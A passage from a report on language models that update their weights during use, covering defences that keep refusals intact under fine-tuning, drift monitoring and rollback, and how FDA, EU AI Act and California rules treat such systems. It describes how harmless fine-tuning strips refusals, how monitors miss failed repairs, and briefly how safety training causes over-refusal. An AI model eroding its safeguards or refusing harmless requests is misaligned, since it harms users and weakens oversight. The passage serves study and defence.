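Projection corrects only an update's starting direction, which is a weakness if Springer and colleagues are right that training curves towards the sensitive directions. This should matter less for an update of one or two steps than for a long training run. Most methods choose the protected directions before training and never revise them, but *ASCENT* (2026) recalculates them periodically. A provider that keeps its updates would probably need to do the same.

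Two related methods protect the model's internal activity instead of particular weights. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) adds a penalty when training shifts the direction of activity that governs refusals, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) tries to preserve the wider pattern around that direction. Both papers report better safety with little loss in task performance.

### Adding safety to the loss

A provider can also change what the update is trying to achieve. SafeAnchor, which Guo and colleagues designed for a series of kept updates, combines its limits on the update with a second term in the loss:

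L_total = L_task + γ L_anchor

L_anchor measures how far the updated model's next-token probabilities on a set of safety prompts have moved from the previous model's, and γ sets the weight of this term.

This kind of penalty does not protect a system that takes only one step per query. Before the first step, the two models are identical, so the penalty is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the first step is the same as it would be without the penalty. In the one-weight model from the first section, the first step takes θ from 2 to 2.2 whatever the value of γ, and the penalty starts to pull θ back only at the second step.

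Mixing a few safety examples into the update avoids this problem, because their loss usually has a non-zero gradient from the start. Ten 50-token examples would add 2% to the work of each step on a 25,000-token lease, but they would be ten times as long as a 50-token question.

Kim and colleagues compared several of these methods after training models on school mathematics. In the table, "not refused" is the share of harmful requests, again mostly reworded ones, that the model didn't refuse, and both measures are in per cent:

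| Method | Llama 2 7B, not refused | Llama 2 7B, maths score | Gemma 2 9B, not refused | Gemma 2 9B, maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20.8 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 69.8 |
| Safety examples mixed in (SafeInstr) | 13.6 | 38.4 | 8.5 | 70.9 |
| Safety training alternating with the task, plus a distance penalty (Lisa) | 10.0 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 65.3 |
| Penalty tied to the alignment direction (AsFT) | 5.3 | 19.7 | 4.8 | 36.6 |
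| Frozen "safety neurons" (SN-Tune) | 27.2 | 39.0 | 36.9 | 74.4 |
| Frozen part in new coordinates (WSR-Tune) | 6.9 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 70.8 |

The penalties made Llama 2 much safer but cut its maths score by more than half. Mixing in safety examples lowered maths scores only a little, but it made Llama 2 safer and not Gemma. Freezing the "safety neurons" made both models less safe than having no limit. WSR-Tune has the best balance of safety and maths ability, but it is the researchers' own method, and the other methods might have done better if their inventors had run them. When the researchers froze important weights of Llama 2 in the ordinary coordinates, the model failed to refuse 9.2% of requests and scored 40.4% in maths. So most of the improvement came from freezing, and the change of coordinates added a little more.

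Mixing in earlier training data can also work better than a penalty in longer training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared the two over 12,000 updates of reinforcement learning on mathematics. No penalty strength matched mixing in earlier data on both maths and retained knowledge. The experiment tested retention of general knowledge, not of refusals.

Safety examples can make a model refuse too much. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) therefore scores a model by its refusal rate on harmful requests minus a multiple of its refusal rate on harmless ones. If the multiple is 0.5, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones scores 75. A model that refuses 88% and 4% scores 86, although it would look worse than the first without the subtraction.

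### Catching drift and undoing it

The provider can also allow updates without limiting them, watch for signs of trouble and, if any appear, block the update, pause learning or return to an earlier version. For a temporary update, the server can do this before the user sees anything, for example by answering from the original weights θ when the likelihood-shift detector flags the updated weights θ′.

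With persistent updates, the provider has to test a model that keeps changing. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testing after every update would be ideal but isn't feasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. Monitors that take less work to run can miss a lot. Lee and colleagues found that removing the two strongest directions from an update restored refusals in four models after short training, but ordinary changes to the training weakened this repair in Llama 3.1 8B. A detector they had calibrated on harmless updates then missed most of the cases where the repair had failed.

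Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline in refusals. Suppose a provider undoes any update that lowers refusals by more than five points from the previous version. An update that lowers them by two points will usually pass, but ten such updates lower them by 20. Comparing each version with θ₀, the model that the developer tested, would catch this decline. SafeAnchor's penalty has the same problem as the provider's rule, because it compares each model with the one before it.

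Undoing a single update is hard if others came after it. In the toy model from the previous section, the first example moves w from 0 to 0.2, and the second moves it from 0.2 to 0.12. If the operator later subtracts the first update, w becomes −0.08, but a model trained only on the second example would have stayed at 0. A clean rollback therefore requires restoring a version saved before the bad update, then either retraining on the later examples or losing what the model learned from them.

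### Training for updates in advance

The last approach is to change θ itself before release, so that its refusals survive updates. Antonelli and colleagues call for research on alignment that takes updates during use into account. In principle, a developer would run the adaptation procedure inside safety training and minimise

L_safe(T(θ, D; λ))

over many kinds of adaptation data D. The model would then learn to refuse with the weights θ′ that actually answer. The extra cost would fall mostly on training, because each training step would have to include an update and work out how the result depends on θ. Models with fast-weight layers would need the least extra work.

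Existing methods mainly defend against people who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. Lee and colleagues list several. Representation Noising removes the model's internal representations of harmful material, Booster adds a term to alignment training that prepares the model for harmful updates, and TAR builds safeguards meant to last through hundreds of training steps. Defences of this general kind have often failed under determined testing, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give this as a reason to want proofs.

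A provider whose users upload leases needs less than that, since its model only has to keep refusing harmful requests after a few small updates on ordinary text. But more safety training alone doesn't seem to be enough, because it didn't preserve refusals when Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama 3.1's weights on harmless examples.

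## How existing rules treat systems that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell, had to regulate changing software before language models began to update themselves. A company normally applies to sell a fixed product, and it has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software that improves with new data would need repeated applications. FDA therefore lets a company submit a plan for future changes with the product, and it reviews the plan and the product together.

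### Plans of change for medical devices

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and FDA published final guidance on AI devices in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three things:

1. a description of the planned modifications
2. the method for developing, validating and implementing them
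3. an assessment of their impact

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures on X-rays. Its plan might say that it will retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner, test each version on 2,000 images that it never trains on, and release only versions that find at least 92% of the fractures. The impact assessment would cover risks such as worse results for children.

If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make these changes without a new application. A version that found only 90% of fractures would fall outside the plan. So would a version that also looked for tumours, because a plan can't give a device a new intended use. The guidance covers both updates that every device receives and updates that differ between hospitals or patients.

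Caption Guidance, which shows users how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart, is an early example of a device with a predetermined change control plan. FDA authorised it in February 2020 and highlighted the manufacturer's use of the plan in its 2021 action plan for AI software. The rule FDA wrote for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes, including the measures and acceptance criteria for testing them.

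The FDA's approach is the closest existing one to procedure evaluation because the agency in effect approves a procedure for producing new versions. However, companies usually test each new version before it reaches patients.

### The EU's rule for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for AI systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include tools for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants (Annex III), and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself.

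A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

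Under the EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, an unplanned change requires a new assessment only if it also affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader and calls for a new assessment after a change that "may affect" compliance. Almost any gradient step may affect accuracy, so a provider following the recital literally would have to reassess after every unplanned update. The definition should carry more weight because it is in the binding part of the Act.

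Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must address any remaining loops with suitable measures.

The hardest word to apply is "pre-determined", since nobody can know what weights a hiring tool will compute from an application that hasn't been written yet. The provider could describe the update rule or promise limits on how the tool's behaviour will change. The Act refers to changes in the system "and its performance", so a description of the training code alone probably isn't enough.

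In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues suggest that a developer could work out in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will appear soon. The certified regions described in the previous section do something similar, but only for small networks. A provider could more easily test a sample of updates and offer a statistical bound on the change in behaviour. It is unsettled whether an assessor would accept this. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, in June the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

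None of these duties applies to providers of high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. It did not change the definition of a substantial modification or Articles 43(4) and 15(4).

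### When a changed general-purpose model creates new duties

The tenant's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, because the Act's entry on justice covers tools for judges and people who settle disputes. The rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots, are more relevant. Since August 2025, they have required providers to document their models and follow a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

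The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply these rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one life cycle, so it treats a fine-tuned or quantised version from the same provider as legally the same model. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

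Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission.

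Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text, so for a given model the test can be approximated by counting tokens. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion, far more than the 125,000 that the tenant's update processes.

| Modification | Tokens processed | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| One temporary adapter | 125,000 | 0.0000025% |
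| One user's adapter after 200 such updates | 25 million | 0.0005% |
| One day of shared training on 10 billion tokens | 10 billion | 0.2% |
| A million temporary adapters a day for 40 days | 5 trillion | 100% |

The last row assumes that the computation for separate adapters is added together, but the Commission's section on modifiers doesn't address this. Adding it together would make little sense if the server discards each adapter, because no model would ever contain more than one update.

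The amount of computation used to change a model is also a poor guide to the effect on its safety. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals. The European Commission's underlying test, whether a change is significant, leaves room to treat such a case differently, but the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third computation threshold as the test itself.

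Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose measuring behaviour instead. One of their measures compares the two models' scores on broad abilities and adds up the differences. The other compares their answers to individual questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the base model and the adapted model each answer 80% of a set of two-choice questions correctly and give the same answer to 92% of them. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions, so κ is (0.92 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.75. The adapted model has the same ability score as the base model but disagrees with it on 8% of the questions.

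The study recommends comparing abilities and leaves the threshold to policymakers. An update that removed refusals but left every ability intact would score zero on that measure. The study notes that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, but leaves a measure of tendencies to future work.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of one, they must publish a transparency report that includes details such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. As enacted, the law doesn't define "substantially modified", but these larger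 developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies.

None of these rules mentions weights that change for a single answer, so applying them to the three cases below is this report's analysis, not any regulator's position.

### A temporary adapter made for one answer

If the company that developed the tenant's model also runs the updates, the Commission fairly clearly doesn't treat θ′ as a new model or give the company a new set of duties. It is less clear whether continuous assessment of systemic risk has to include models with the updated weights. I think it should, because the Commission counts use as part of a model's life cycle, and θ′ produces the answers during use.

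A hiring tool that adapted its weights to each application and then reset them would be harder to classify. It would learn from every applicant but start from the same weights for the next, so it is unclear whether it would "continue to learn" in the Act's sense. If it does, the provider can describe the updates in advance under Article 43(4). If it doesn't, the first assessment has to cover the updating like any other function of the product. Either way, the provider should carry out the assessment with the updating switched on.

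A provider might also add per-query updates to a hiring tool that it had assessed without them. Article 43(4) wouldn't exempt this change, because the first assessment didn't include it. The change would be a substantial modification if it affected compliance, for example by making the tool less accurate for some groups of applicants. The provider would have to run tests to find out.

Switching on the updates is also the most natural time for a frontier developer in California to ask whether it is deploying a substantially modified version of its model, because no developer could publish a transparency report before every answer. The law lets the developer decide that it is not.

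A change control plan could in principle cover a medical device that adapts to each patient's scan, because FDA allows updates that differ between patients. Validating those updates would be difficult, because either the device would have to check each one while the doctor waited, or FDA would have to accept tests done beforehand on a sample of them. It is unclear whether FDA would accept such tests.

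### An adapter kept for one user

Suppose the hiring tool has a separate adapter for each employer, which learns from the candidates that the employer invites to interview. If the tool slightly favours graduates of one university, more of them get interviews, and the adapter then learns that the employer prefers them. Article 15(4) covers this kind of feedback loop. The provider could respond by regularly comparing each adapter's rankings with those of the base model, or by training only on decisions that employers made without seeing the tool's ranking.

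The Act is less clear about who is responsible for a change. Under Article 25, a customer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the 2026 amendments require the original provider to give the new one documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing. But when an employer's choices push its adapter outside the plan, the Act doesn't settle whether the modification was made by the employer, which supplied the data, or by the original provider, which ran the training.

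The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a general-purpose model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. By that standard, the company running a hosted service would often be responsible for its customers' adapters. The same reasoning would suit the hiring tool, although the Commission applies it only to general-purpose models.

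Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues also consider a model that runs on a user's laptop and learns the user's habits. The original provider can't see these updates, so it could hardly reassess the risks after each one. The researchers don't count a chatbot's memory feature as a change to the model, because it changes only the text the model reads. A notes file that weakened an agent's refusals would therefore not count as a change to the model, though it might count as a change to the wider AI system.

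### A shared model updated every day

Daily updates to one shared model fit the existing rules best, because the provider can test each version before release, as Cursor does with its coding model. A medical device company could include such updates in a change control plan. A provider of a high-risk system in the EU could describe the updates, and the tests each version must pass, at the first assessment. The European Commission would still consider an updated general-purpose model to be one model, and its developer would have to keep the documentation and risk assessment current.

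A company that updated someone else's model might eventually cross the one-third threshold. At 10 billion tokens a day, the example in the table would reach it in 500 days if the daily updates count as one modification. That seems a fair reading when every update builds on the last, but the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

Gradual drift is a problem under both the EU and the California rules. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as "a change", but a hundred daily changes could each be too small to affect compliance and together make a hiring tool clearly less accurate. A developer in California could likewise decide every day that the latest version was not substantially modified. As with a slow loss of refusals, the remedy is to compare the current version with the original, which providers could do without waiting for a regulator.

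The amended AI Act also has a grace period that could last a long time for systems that learn. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply have to comply only if their designs change significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change. A company that began selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could argue that daily learning was part of the original design, so a thousand updates to the weights had not changed that design.
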